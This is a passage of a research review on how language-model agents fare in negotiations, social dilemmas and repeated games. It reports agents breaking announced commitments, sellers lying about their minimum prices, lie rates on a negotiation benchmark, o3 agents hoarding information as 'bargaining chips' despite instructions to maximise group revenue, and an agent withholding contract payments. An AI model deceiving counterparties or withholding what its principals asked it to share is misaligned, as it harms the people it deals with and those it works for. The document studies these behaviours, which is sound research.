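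The agents were less careful about the terms they agreed to than about breaches. When Sajja and colleagues had the models negotiate their own contracts, 159 of 162 negotiations ended in agreement, but in 15.1 per cent of those agreements at least one side could expect to do better with no deal. None of the contracts included optional clauses for handling shortfalls unless the prompt encouraged them. A high rate of retaliation against breaches offers no protection against someone who profits from lopsided terms, because they never have to break the contract.

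An adversary that changes its behaviour partway through is harder to handle than a fixed one, and there is less evidence about how models cope with it. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested language models against 240 classical strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and reports that the models scored as well as the best of those strategies. The models noticed a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds and adjusted, but they adapted less well than people did. A delay of a few rounds does little harm when the stakes are the same in every round, but it does much more if the opponent can behave well through the small transactions and wait for a large one.

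## The view that losses come from misread signals and weak strategy

An agent can lose to a co-player because it misreads a message or plays badly, even if it isn't too generous. Suppose two agents each announce that they will take the modest option in a shared purchase. If one means it as a promise and the other as small talk, the first will lose money, even if it is normally quick to retaliate. A false claim about the rules can mislead an agent in a similar way. An agent may also understand its co-player and still make poor offers. If most losses happen this way, making agents less generous won't help much and may drive away good partners. Agents would need more skill and a shared understanding of what their messages commit them to.

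### Announcements that bind nobody

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan stating which action it intended to take and which it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, so later speakers could read the earlier ones. Finally, each agent privately chose its real action, which did not have to match its announcement. Afterwards, the agents saw what everyone had said, done and earned, and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Those ratings were included in the next round's planning prompt.

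Shi and colleagues could use the private plan to distinguish an agent that meant to mislead from one that changed its mind after hearing the others. The plan is only self-reported intent, though, and may not reflect what drives the model's choice.

The agents, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick, played six games. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who orders it and costs 8, while a cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. Ordering the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 1.2 to their share of the bill, so each diner is better off ordering it whatever the others do. But if everyone orders it, each diner ends up with a net gain of 2, instead of the 3 they would get if everyone ordered the cheap dish.

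The other games involve a bar that is fun only when fewer than half the group go, a lake that collapses if the group catches too many fish, a chore that needs one volunteer, a shared fund, and a team whose reward depends on the member who makes the least effort. The table shows the share of announcements that agents did not follow when all five ran the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
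|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Crowded bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Shared lake | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Shared fund | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude kept every announcement in the weakest-link game and broke most of them in the volunteer's dilemma. When GPT and Llama broke their word in the diner's dilemma, they had nearly always planned to. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT had planned to break only 4.5 per cent of the announcements it broke, and mostly changed its decision after hearing the other players.

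### Broken announcements that hurt nobody

GPT and Llama agents broke almost the same share of their announcements in the diner's dilemma, with opposite results. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one. Because they all deceived one another this way, none gained an advantage over the others, and each earned 2.00. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, which benefited the rest of the group. They earned 2.99 each, almost exactly the payoff for full cooperation.

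Agents can announce their choices honestly without cooperating. Claude groups broke every announcement in the first round and only 6 per cent in the second, but their earnings stayed at about 2.00 per round. They had stopped promising to order the cheap dish but kept ordering the expensive one.

### One odd agent out

Shi and colleagues did find exploitation when they mixed the models. These are average payoffs per round in the diner's dilemma when one agent differed from the other four and announced first.

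| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent's payoff | Payoff of each other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gaps between Llama and the other models appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. When Llama announced last, after hearing everyone else, its payoff fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

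If all the agents cooperate by ordering the cheap dish, each earns 3. A lone GPT or Claude agent earned more than 3 while the four Llamas earned less, which is exploitation in the full sense. A lone Llama also lost heavily, but the agents that beat it earned less than 3 too, so they would all have done better by cooperating.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to a mismatch in how models interpret announcements. Llama acts as if an announcement were a commitment and adjusts to it, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk, the game-theory term for a nonbinding message that has no direct effect on payoffs. The agents can't have learned this from experience, since the gap appeared before they had seen any results.

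The payoffs themselves raise a doubt about this explanation. Suppose the other four agents always order the expensive dish and Llama orders the cheap one in a share p of the rounds. Then:

Llama's average payoff = 2 − 3.8p

each other agent's average payoff = 2 + 1.2p

When Llama played with Claude agents, both equations give a p of about 0.52, so Llama ordered the cheap dish in roughly half the rounds. But those Claude agents broke only 14 per cent of their announcements. Most of the time they said truthfully that they would order the expensive dish, and Llama often chose the cheap one anyway. The GPT agents broke 79 per cent of their announcements, and both equations give a p of about 0.31 for Llama's games with them. If misplaced trust in announcements were the main cause of Llama's losses, Llama should have lost more to the GPT agents than to the Claude agents.

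Llama seems to lose at least partly because it tends to order the cheap dish whatever the other agents announce, as the all-Llama groups did. That would fit the view that cooperative agents are easily exploited better than the view that they misread signals. Running the same games without announcements would help separate the two explanations, but Shi and colleagues included announcements in every game.

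Adding a second Llama made the results even harder to explain. Two Llamas among three GPT agents earned 4.38 each while the GPT agents earned 1.53, so this time the Llamas exploited the GPT agents. Two Llamas among three Claude agents still lost badly. Shi and colleagues recommend testing the actual combination of models before deploying it, and this reversal supports that advice.

A large gap in payoffs can also arise without a victim. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in the bar game as minimal, but their full results include one of 8.51. A lone Claude agent that announced last in a group of Llamas earned 8.55 per round, while each Llama earned 0.04. The Llamas hadn't lost anything, because all-Llama groups earned only 0.01. They habitually announced they would go to the bar and then stayed home, which left the bar empty for Claude.

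### Knowing what the other side wants

Weak strategy is easier to isolate in bargaining, where an experimenter can tell an agent what its co-player wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two agents negotiate a car sale in which they had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had its own private weights for the terms, and its score ran from 0 for the worst deal it could accept to 1 for its ideal deal. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with advice never to concede anything without getting something back. Qwen3-235B played both roles in 100 negotiations for each arrangement.

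| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller the list helped the buyer. The seller's score fell by 0.044, which is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller. With DeepSeek-R1 in both roles, informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016.

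The agents hadn't overlooked the list. Another language model read their reasoning and identified their beliefs about the other side. By the middle of a negotiation, roughly 70 per cent of the informed agents' beliefs were correct, a modest result given that the answers were in their prompt. However, agents without the list also did better than chance, so they were learning something from the conversation.

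Cosentino and colleagues then checked what the agents did with these beliefs. Whenever an agent changed its offer, they measured how far the offer moved toward what the agent thought the other side wanted, and also how far it moved toward the agent's own top priorities:

own gain = average over the agent's top priorities of (preferred direction × change in the offer)

The preferred direction is +1 if the agent wants more of something and −1 if it wants less. A skilled negotiator trades things it cares little about for things it cares a lot about, so its own gain should be positive even when it makes a concession. These agents' own gain was usually close to zero or negative. When buyer and seller wanted different options for features such as the model or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases, and sellers who conceded on the model or interior got no noticeably higher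 price.

Making agents plan their trades did not fix this. In a further experiment, each agent had to name one thing to concede and one thing to demand before every offer. Among informed pairs, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the deals were no more efficient. In one case, the two sides made proposals that were each sensible but did not build on each other. The buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in exchange for a 7,000-dollar trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering free accessories if the allowance went back to 5,000 dollars.

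Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents understood their partners but couldn't bargain strategically over several turns. But their results don't rule out excessive agreeableness, because a seller that gives customers what they want and asks for nothing back behaves much as an overly helpful assistant would. The prompts also encouraged agreeableness. Both sides' prompts included the line "Making a deal is important!" and an instruction to converge from the sixteenth turn. These instructions can't fully explain the seller's behavior, because the Qwen buyers received them too and tended to hold back what the seller wanted.

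The same results count against the view that current models are more often the exploiters. A Qwen seller that had a list of the buyer's priorities and explicit instructions to use them as leverage still could not profit from them. But the models tested, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both date from 2025, and the agents that cheated on catering contracts were newer.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

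Agents can fail to cooperate even when none of them has anything to gain from withholding help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model 20 rounds to complete as many tasks as possible. Each task needed four pieces of information, usually held by other agents. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they liked. An agent neither gained nor lost anything by sending a piece, and it kept its own copy. Every agent was instructed in its prompt to maximise the whole group's revenue.

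Yadav and colleagues compared eight models with a ceiling of about 204 tasks, the number completed by a simple program that always asked, always sent and always submitted. To find out where the models fell short, they then automated either the requests or the replies and left the rest to the model. The table shows the output of six of the eight models as a share of the program's.

| Model | Normal play | Replies automated | Requests automated |
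|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 14.4% | 30.1% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the job, since it reached 94.9 per cent when the system answered every request for it. When it handled requests itself, it tried to trade information, which is a poor strategy when every agent can have all of it without giving anything up. Its private notes described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", and 39.3 per cent of them contained similar language about leverage or withholding. None of the notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. Giving agents a small bonus for each piece they sent nearly tripled o3's output.

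The cause of o3-mini's collapse under automated requests is less clear. Yadav and colleagues attribute it to withholding, but only 0.1 per cent of the model's notes contained language about withholding. It answered 76.5 per cent of requests in that condition and submitted only 60.7 per cent of the tasks it could have finished, so some of the shortfall looks like failure to act. The evidence that more capable models cooperate less is also weak, because it rests largely on o3 doing worse than o3-mini in normal play, and that difference almost disappears when requests are automatic. Across all eight models, capability and output were essentially unrelated.

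These groups had no adversary and nobody profited, so none of this is exploitation, but it matters to anyone who tests for exploitation. A tester who added a saboteur to a team of o3 agents and saw the team finish a sixth of its work might blame the saboteur, even though the team would have done no better without one.

### The objection from simple games

Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that toy experiments with current models can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The games are too simple, and the classic ones were probably in the models' training data. Small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Agents may also be too poor at pursuing goals for their "cooperation" or "defection" to mean much, or may behave differently because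 they detect that they are being tested. Tilli would rather measure one property at a time across many varied tasks, such as whether an agent keeps its commitments or can judge who is trustworthy.

This objection most weakens the cooperation rates from the prisoner's dilemma, such as Qwen's perfect record in Gao and Raffo's single 100-round game. It also weakens Shi and colleagues' figures for broken announcements, because they used one set of prompts for games that economists have studied for decades, and the rules of the bar game include its usual name, El Farol. They warn against treating their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

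The car negotiations are less vulnerable to memorisation because the weights changed every time, but the agents were prompted to reach a deal, which may have affected how much they conceded. Yadav and colleagues' game isn't a textbook one, and their automation tests changed one part of the task at a time. But adding a three-step instruction to request, send and submit doubled GPT-5-mini's output, so its low score in normal play depended heavily on the prompt.

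Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than the rates themselves. A lone Claude agent beat four Llama agents that had the same instructions, so the wording alone doesn't explain why Claude won, though different wording might have changed the winner.

Tilli's point about competence applies less well to the newest models. GPT-5.6 Sol withheld catering payments, which is hard to explain as confusion. The point is still a fair warning about Qwen's car sellers, whose concessions could reflect either generosity or a lack of skill.

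## How much agents concede to a hard or dishonest negotiator

The car sellers that made concessions to ordinary buyers might do far worse against someone who bargains hard or lies. Measuring how much worse requires both the surplus, which is what a negotiator gains from a deal above the least it could accept, and the deal rate, which is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) illustrate surplus with a kilogram of rice. The buyer can get the rice elsewhere for $2 and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1, so any price in between benefits both. At $1.50, each gains a surplus of 50 cents.

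Suppose three sellers trade in this market. A soft seller settles for $1.40, another splits the difference, and a third insists on $1.90 and loses six out of ten buyers.

| Seller | Price | Seller's surplus per deal | Deal rate | Seller's average surplus | Buyer's average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 1.40 | 0.40 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Even | 1.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 1.90 | 0.90 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.04 |

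The hard seller earns the most per deal but the least overall. It would have to close more than 56 per cent of its negotiations to earn more than the seller who splits evenly. An experimenter who leaves out failed negotiations will therefore overrate hard bargaining. Measuring only the deal rate is just as misleading, because a buyer who pays 1.99 dollars every time has a perfect one. The hard seller also harms its buyers, who average 4 cents instead of 50, but this is not exploitation in the full sense because the seller ends up worse off too.

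### One greedy player among six

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how a hard bargainer affects a group. Six agents negotiated over a project such as an airport. One proposed it, another funded it and held a veto, and the other four included beneficiaries, opponents and parties who wanted restrictions. They had to settle five issues, which gave 720 possible deals. Each agent had secret scores for the options, adding up to at most 100, and a minimum score it could accept.

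The agents took 24 turns in all. On its turn, an agent read the last six public messages, reasoned in private, and backed an earlier deal or suggested a new one. At the end, the proposer made a final offer, which passed if it met the minimums of at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder.

Abdelnabi and colleagues set each agent's attitude in its prompt. They told compromising agents that any acceptable deal was better than none and that they should accommodate the others. They told a greedy agent to get as much as it could while still aiming for an agreement. They told an adversarial agent to sabotage the talks, or at least to maximise its own score if the talks seemed likely to succeed. Its method was to isolate one party by pushing deals that party would oppose and the rest might support. It scored more than 100 if the talks failed, so no deal could score as high as a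 breakdown. The researchers didn't tell any agent which particular deals to propose or what the other agents wanted from the talks.

One formula describes all three attitudes:

value of a deal = own weight × own score + sum over the other parties of (weight × that party's estimated score)

A compromising agent gives its own score no more weight than anyone else's, while a greedy agent gives it far more. The adversary is as self-interested as the greedy agent but also gives its target's score a negative weight, so the target's losses count as gains. The agents received these goals as verbal instructions and never saw the weighting formula. GPT-4 made proposals that fit the instructions, but GPT-3.5 could not.

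| GPT-4 agents in the group | Negotiations ending in a valid deal |
|---|---|
| All compromising | 81% |
| One greedy party that wanted restrictions | 57% |
| Greedy proposer | 27% |
| Two greedy beneficiaries | 65% |
| Adversary choosing its own target | 63% |
| Adversary with an assigned target | 58% |

Only the greedy proposer's effect is clear. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each experiment only 20 times, so chance could account for much of the other drops. The adversarial games also had a stricter test, because a deal had to satisfy all five remaining parties, whereas a group without an adversary could leave one party unhappy. Prompts mattered about as much as greed. When the researchers removed an instruction to infer the other parties' preferences, the success rate of six compromising agents fell from 81 to 60 per cent.

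When talks broke down, each ordinary party got only its minimum score, so greed often left everyone worse off. In some games with a greedy agent, though, the talks gradually moved toward a final deal that gave that agent too much at the expense of the others, sometimes including the proposer who wrote it. The adversary was less successful when it chose its own target, because its proposals so plainly went against the majority's wishes that the other agents often ignored them and repeated what most of the group wanted. It did better against an assigned target, especially when its own preferences matched those of the proposer and the funder. The target then scored lower in the final deal, and these two parties, the most powerful in the game, had helped cause this although neither had hostile instructions.

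All of the victims were instructed to compromise, so these games show what obedient agents gave up in 2023 but are weak evidence of what a model does by default. Some of the weaker models' concessions were mistakes. GPT-3.5 agents proposed deals below their own minimum 19 per cent of the time and revealed their secret scores in 25 per cent of their public messages, which lets an opponent work out how far to push. GPT-4's figures were 1.4 per cent and zero.

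### Agreeable personas

If an agent loses money by being accommodating, changing how accommodating it is should change the result. Several experimenters have tried this by writing a personality into the prompt. They use the Big Five, psychologists' standard set of traits, which includes agreeableness, roughly the tendency to be kind, trusting and cooperative.

In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) gave GPT-4-turbo ten personas, a high and a low version of each of five traits, and had every persona bargain with every other. In the simpler game, two agents had six rounds to divide 100 dollars, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The highly agreeable persona was the most exploitable of the ten and did not come out ahead of any opponent. The disagreeable persona averaged 67 dollars against it when making the opening offer and 59 dollars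 when replying.

Those averages leave out the games that ended without a deal, and the disagreeable persona had one of the highest failure rates. It never reached agreement with a copy of itself, with the highly conscientious persona or with the one low in openness. A negotiator that takes 67 dollars per deal has to close 75 per cent of its negotiations to match one that closes every deal at an even split, and at 59 dollars it has to close 85 per cent. Across all pairings in this game, only 64.3 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal. When Noh and Chang counted the failures, the accommodating personas had the highest average payoffs.

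The gap between the two personas also shrank when there was more to trade. In another version, the agents divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. One agent valued them at 1, 2 and 3 dollars each, and the other at 3, 2 and 1. Splitting every pile in half gives each side 30 dollars, but if each takes all of the item it values most and they split the bananas, both get 40. Agreeable agents were good at finding such trades. The disagreeable persona was worse at finding them but did about as well per deal. Across all games, 89 per cent ended in agreement.

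*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) measured concession directly in a refund dispute. A buyer with a persona demanded a full refund, and a seller with no persona wanted the buyer to take down a bad review. Concession was the percentage of the full refund that the buyer had stopped asking for. By the last turns, the highly agreeable buyer had conceded more than 40 per cent, while the disagreeable buyer's concession stayed below 10 per cent for most of the conversation.

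The disagreeable buyer conceded less but reached no agreements, and the agreeable buyer reached agreement in only 20 per cent of its negotiations. The concession figures overstate what the agreeable buyer lost, because an offer to take 60 per cent of a refund costs the buyer nothing if the seller never accepts it. Still, the agreeable buyer conceded a great deal to a seller that was an ordinary agent with no instructions to press its advantage.

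Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, gave the buyer and seller the same persona and counted how often the two agreed on a price for a consumer product. They also tried a milder description of low agreeableness, someone direct, candid and sceptical of consensus, because the usual words, such as "unkind" and "cold", may merely provoke hostility.

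| Model | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Direct and sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

Each figure comes from 100 negotiations. Elsewhere in the paper, Keluskar and colleagues give Claude's rate without a persona as 40 per cent, which would make the increase smaller but not remove it.

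The disagreeable agents still bargained. GPT-4o with that persona moved from its opening price in 90 per cent of negotiations, close to the 95 per cent without a persona, but it almost never accepted an offer. Softer wording restored some of the deals but left every model well below its normal deal rate. So a prompt that tells an agent to be tough can easily cost its owner more in lost deals than it gains in price, at least against an equally tough opponent. Both sides always had the same persona, so the experiment didn't test how much a disagreeable agent would take from an agreeable one.

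These experiments partly support the view that cooperative agents are easily exploited. Agents with agreeable personas give away more per deal. But making an agent disagreeable would usually lose its owner money, and the largest measured transfer, 67 dollars against 33, came from an old model that was instructed to be accommodating.

### Lies that did not pay

A dishonest negotiator tries to mislead the other side about its own limits. If a rice seller persuades the buyer that its costs are $1.80, a price of $1.90 looks fair. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested how well this works with newer models, giving them a short description of a shopper or a shopkeeper but no tough or kind persona.

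Two copies of the same model haggled over groceries such as rice, salt and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, both sides submitted a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. If they never agreed, both got nothing. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both sides. In some negotiations, each agent knew both limits. In others, only one agent knew both, and its partner knew just the range containing the hidden limit.

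In economic theory, the informed side has a large advantage here. A seller who knows that the buyer will pay up to 2 dollars can hold out for 1.95, while the buyer can't tell whether that price is generous or outrageous. Among the agents, however, the uninformed side got the larger share of the available surplus.

| Model | Informed seller | Uninformed buyer | Informed buyer | Uninformed seller |
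|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 70.1% | 31.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 69.4% | 35.1% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 66.1% | 36.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 59.2% | 33.4% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 58.3% | 34.5% | 64.3% |

With a seller's minimum of 1 dollar and a buyer's maximum of 2 dollars, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that knew both limits would have sold the rice for about 1.29 dollars. A seller that didn't know the buyer's limit would have got about 1.68 dollars. When both sides knew both limits, all five models split the surplus almost evenly. Deal rates stayed between 97.5 and 100 per cent throughout, so failed negotiations explain almost none of these differences.

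The informed agents did try to mislead. GPT-5.2 judged each conversation and rated how honest the informed agent was about its own limit, from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (open even against its own interest). A score of 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 2 meant keeping quiet without lying. Informed agents averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller whose true minimum was $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". A Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum about a dollar above its real one.

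The uninformed agents averaged 2.25 to 2.69 on a similar scale for credulity, where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust without pushing back. They were a little too trusting but still got the better deal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain this by the opening offers. The uninformed agent started with an ambitious price, and the informed agent moved toward it. A seller who knows that the buyer's limit is 2 dollars has no reason to ask for 2.50, but one who doesn't know may well open there. The paper also attributes the price gaps to deceptive agents meeting credulous ones, but that would have favored the deceptive agents, who got the worse deal.

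Cosentino and colleagues found something similar in car negotiations, where a list of the buyer's priorities did not help the seller. The newer models in the grocery experiment were no better at using what they knew. These results fit the view that losses come from weak strategy, and they weaken the idea that current models are skilled exploiters in every setting. The agents that cheated on catering contracts only had to stop paying, whereas profiting from private information requires an agent to hold a position for several rounds while its partner pushes back.

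These results don't show that a trusting agent is safe. In the main comparison, every liar was a copy of the model it lied to and conceded as readily, so the experiment never paired a credulous buyer with a seller who lied and then refused to concede. However, a seller that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit did push the average price above an untrained buyer's limit. The experiment also never required the informed side to tell the truth, so the liars may have earned even less without lying. One of the five models tested also produced the honesty ratings.

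Agents were warier when neither side knew the other's limit. The four Anthropic and OpenAI models then scored between 1.44 and 1.89 on credulity, below the neutral point. They have good reason to be careful, since ordinary negotiating agents lie even when nobody has given them an adversarial role. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, reports lie rates of about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with rates in the single or low double digits for xAI's models.

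### Opponents who won't move

A rigid negotiator can win concessions without lying, by making a demand and waiting, though two rigid negotiators will never reach a deal. Suppose a rice seller will never go below 1.90 dollars and the rice is worth 2.00 dollars to the buyer. The buyer gains 10 cents by accepting and nothing by refusing, so accepting is the right choice in a single negotiation. Always accepting is a bad habit, however, because sellers who can predict it all have a reason to ask for 1.90. A buyer who sometimes walks away gives up 10 cents each time but makes rigid demands less profitable.

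Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues tested a strategy of this sort in their 2025 paper *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. They had nine language-model agents, some simple rule-based strategies and agents trained by reinforcement learning divide sets of items that each side valued in its own way. They then treated the choice of agent as a game in which each owner picks one agent to send into the market. They used the average result of every pairing to work out which mixes of agents are stable, meaning that no owner would gain by switching agents, and how much an owner would lose by sticking with a poor choice.

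A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit and also best balanced the total value of a deal with how fairly it was divided. Gradually adding strategic advice to the prompts reduced the agents' most blatant mistakes.

This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in Payne and Alloui-Cros's prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Those tournaments used older or smaller OpenAI models, but the difference between the games probably matters too. Defecting against a defector limits a player's losses, whereas answering a rigid demand with another loses the deal. An agent that retaliates well in one game may have no good response in the other, so a model's reputation for toughness doesn't carry over between them.

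Some agents refuse bad offers even when refusing leaves them with nothing. In Noh and Chang's game with fruit and crepes, 130 negotiations reached the sixth and last round, where the agent replying had to accept the offer or get zero. It refused in 64 of them. In textbook theory, an agent should accept any positive amount in the last round, so in the game with 100 dollars the agent making the last offer should be able to keep 99. Noh and Chang call the refusals irrational but also suggest that they may limit exploitation. They would do so only if the greedy side expected them, and otherwise both sides lose.

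*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* covers auctions, markets and games about funding public goods, all simple enough to calculate what perfectly rational players would do. It reports that language models conceded too much, gave in to strategic pressure and were susceptible to anchoring, in which an opening number pulls later judgments toward it. Part of its evidence is how far the agents' play was from the rational solution. That distance alone doesn't establish that an agent can be exploited, because the uninformed agents in the grocery negotiations strayed far from the predicted outcome and profited from it. The paper's comparisons with adversarial opponents are a more direct test of exploitation.

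*LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, found agents to be rigid rather than soft. It compared how four language models and human negotiators changed their offers over time. People adjusted to the situation, while the models opened near the extreme of what the other side could accept and then aimed for much the same point whether their bargaining position was strong or weak. An agent can still be both soft and rigid, because if it ignores its bargaining power, it will concede too much when it could safely wait and hold out too long when it should settle. A hard opponent benefits from the first mistake, and the second may partly explain why some experiments have such low deal rates.

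How much an agent concedes may depend heavily on how its ability compares with its opponent's. Miceli-Barone and colleagues always paired a model with itself, which hides any advantage a stronger model has over a weaker one. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* addresses this with more than 30 models and more than 5,000 games, in which agents divided items, bargained over treaties or agreed on a shared budget. More capable agents produced more value together, but the stronger ones also took more surplus from the weaker ones. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the ability range of current leading models. Gaps in ability mattered less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games, and longer reasoning did not reliably get a model a better deal.

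Abdelnabi and colleagues saw a cruder version of this in 2023. When GPT-3.5 played the proposer in a group of GPT-4 agents, the share of negotiations with a valid deal fell from 81 to 50 per cent and everyone was worse off. The newer results suggest that a weak negotiator now benefits its opponents, because they are good enough to close the deal and keep more of the gains. The choice of model therefore affects fairness between owners. Someone whose cheap agent negotiates with a company's expensive one may lose money even if neither agent was told to be greedy.

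### Taking the first offer

A negotiator's strength comes largely from its alternatives. The rice buyer's limit was 2 dollars because it could get rice elsewhere at that price. If another shop sells the same rice for 1.30 dollars, the buyer should refuse to pay more than 1.30 anywhere. If it never asks that shop, it may agree to pay up to 70 cents more than it needs to.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which agents can make this mistake. Assistant agents shop for customers, and service agents sell for businesses, which in these experiments are Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The customers, businesses and payments are all simulated. An assistant looking for, say, a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking searches a catalogue, messages several businesses, receives proposals and pays for one of them. It doesn't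 know in advance which businesses can meet the request or at what price, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget.

Leading models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search returned ideal matches. Their performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models also had a severe bias toward the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as a better offer. Bansal and colleagues say the market is also meant to measure vulnerability to manipulation, but a seller has little need to manipulate an agent with this bias, because it can charge more or offer something worse as long as it replies before its competitors.

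This kind of concession doesn't show up in most of the other experiments, because they pair one buyer with one seller. An assistant that takes the first acceptable proposal has an excellent deal rate and leaves the customer with a positive surplus on nearly every order. The loss appears only when those deals are compared with the offers that arrived later. Requiring the agent to collect several proposals before paying might recover that money. A market operator could enforce a similar rule by holding all replies until a deadline, so that sellers gained nothing by replying first. Making the agent less agreeable in conversation wouldn't help, because it accepts before any haggling begins.

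## Whether agents forgive repeated defectors too readily

An assistant that overpays a shop loses money once, but an agent in a repeated game can lose to the same co-player many times if it resumes cooperating after each defection. Although some forgiveness is useful, an agent that forgives too readily makes defection profitable for its co-players.

Tit-for-tat forgives a defection only after the other player cooperates again. A more generous player sometimes cooperates right after a defection. This can be too generous, because it gives the defector another chance to take 5 points.

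### The forgiveness limit

An agent playing generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its co-player cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its co-player defects. Setting q to 0 gives ordinary tit-for-tat, and setting it to 1 gives unconditional cooperation.

Now suppose the co-player defects once in a long game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, then goes back to cooperating. The defection earns it 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round it earns 3 points if the agent forgives, which happens with probability q, and 0 if the agent retaliates, so retaliation lowers its expected score by 3(1 − q) points. After that, both cooperate as before.

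net gain from one defection = 2 − 3(1 − q)

This is positive when q is above 1/3. A co-player that defects in every round earns 5 points whenever the agent forgives and 1 point whenever it doesn't:

average payoff from constant defection = 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

A constant defector averages more than the 3 points a round from mutual cooperation only if the agent forgives more than half of its defections. So an agent that forgives 40 per cent of defections looks safe when tested with a constant defector, which averages 2.6 points a round, but a co-player that defects occasionally still profits from it.

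How often an agent can safely forgive depends on the payoffs. In Gao and Raffo's game, where defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of the usual 5, an agent can safely forgive up to two-thirds of defections. If the same move earned 6 points, certain retaliation would only just cancel the gain, so the agent couldn't safely forgive any. The limit also falls when the game may end before the agent can retaliate. With the usual 5 points, the limit is 1 − 2/(3w), where w is the chance of another round. That is 26 per cent when w is 90 per cent and 11 per cent when w is 75 per cent. When w is below two-thirds, even certain retaliation doesn't deter a one-off defection.

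A single probability of forgiveness doesn't describe every agent. If an agent forgives only the first defection, a co-player who knows this can gain 2 points only once. Forgiving one defection is therefore weak evidence that a repeated defector can exploit the agent.

### Why some forgiveness is needed

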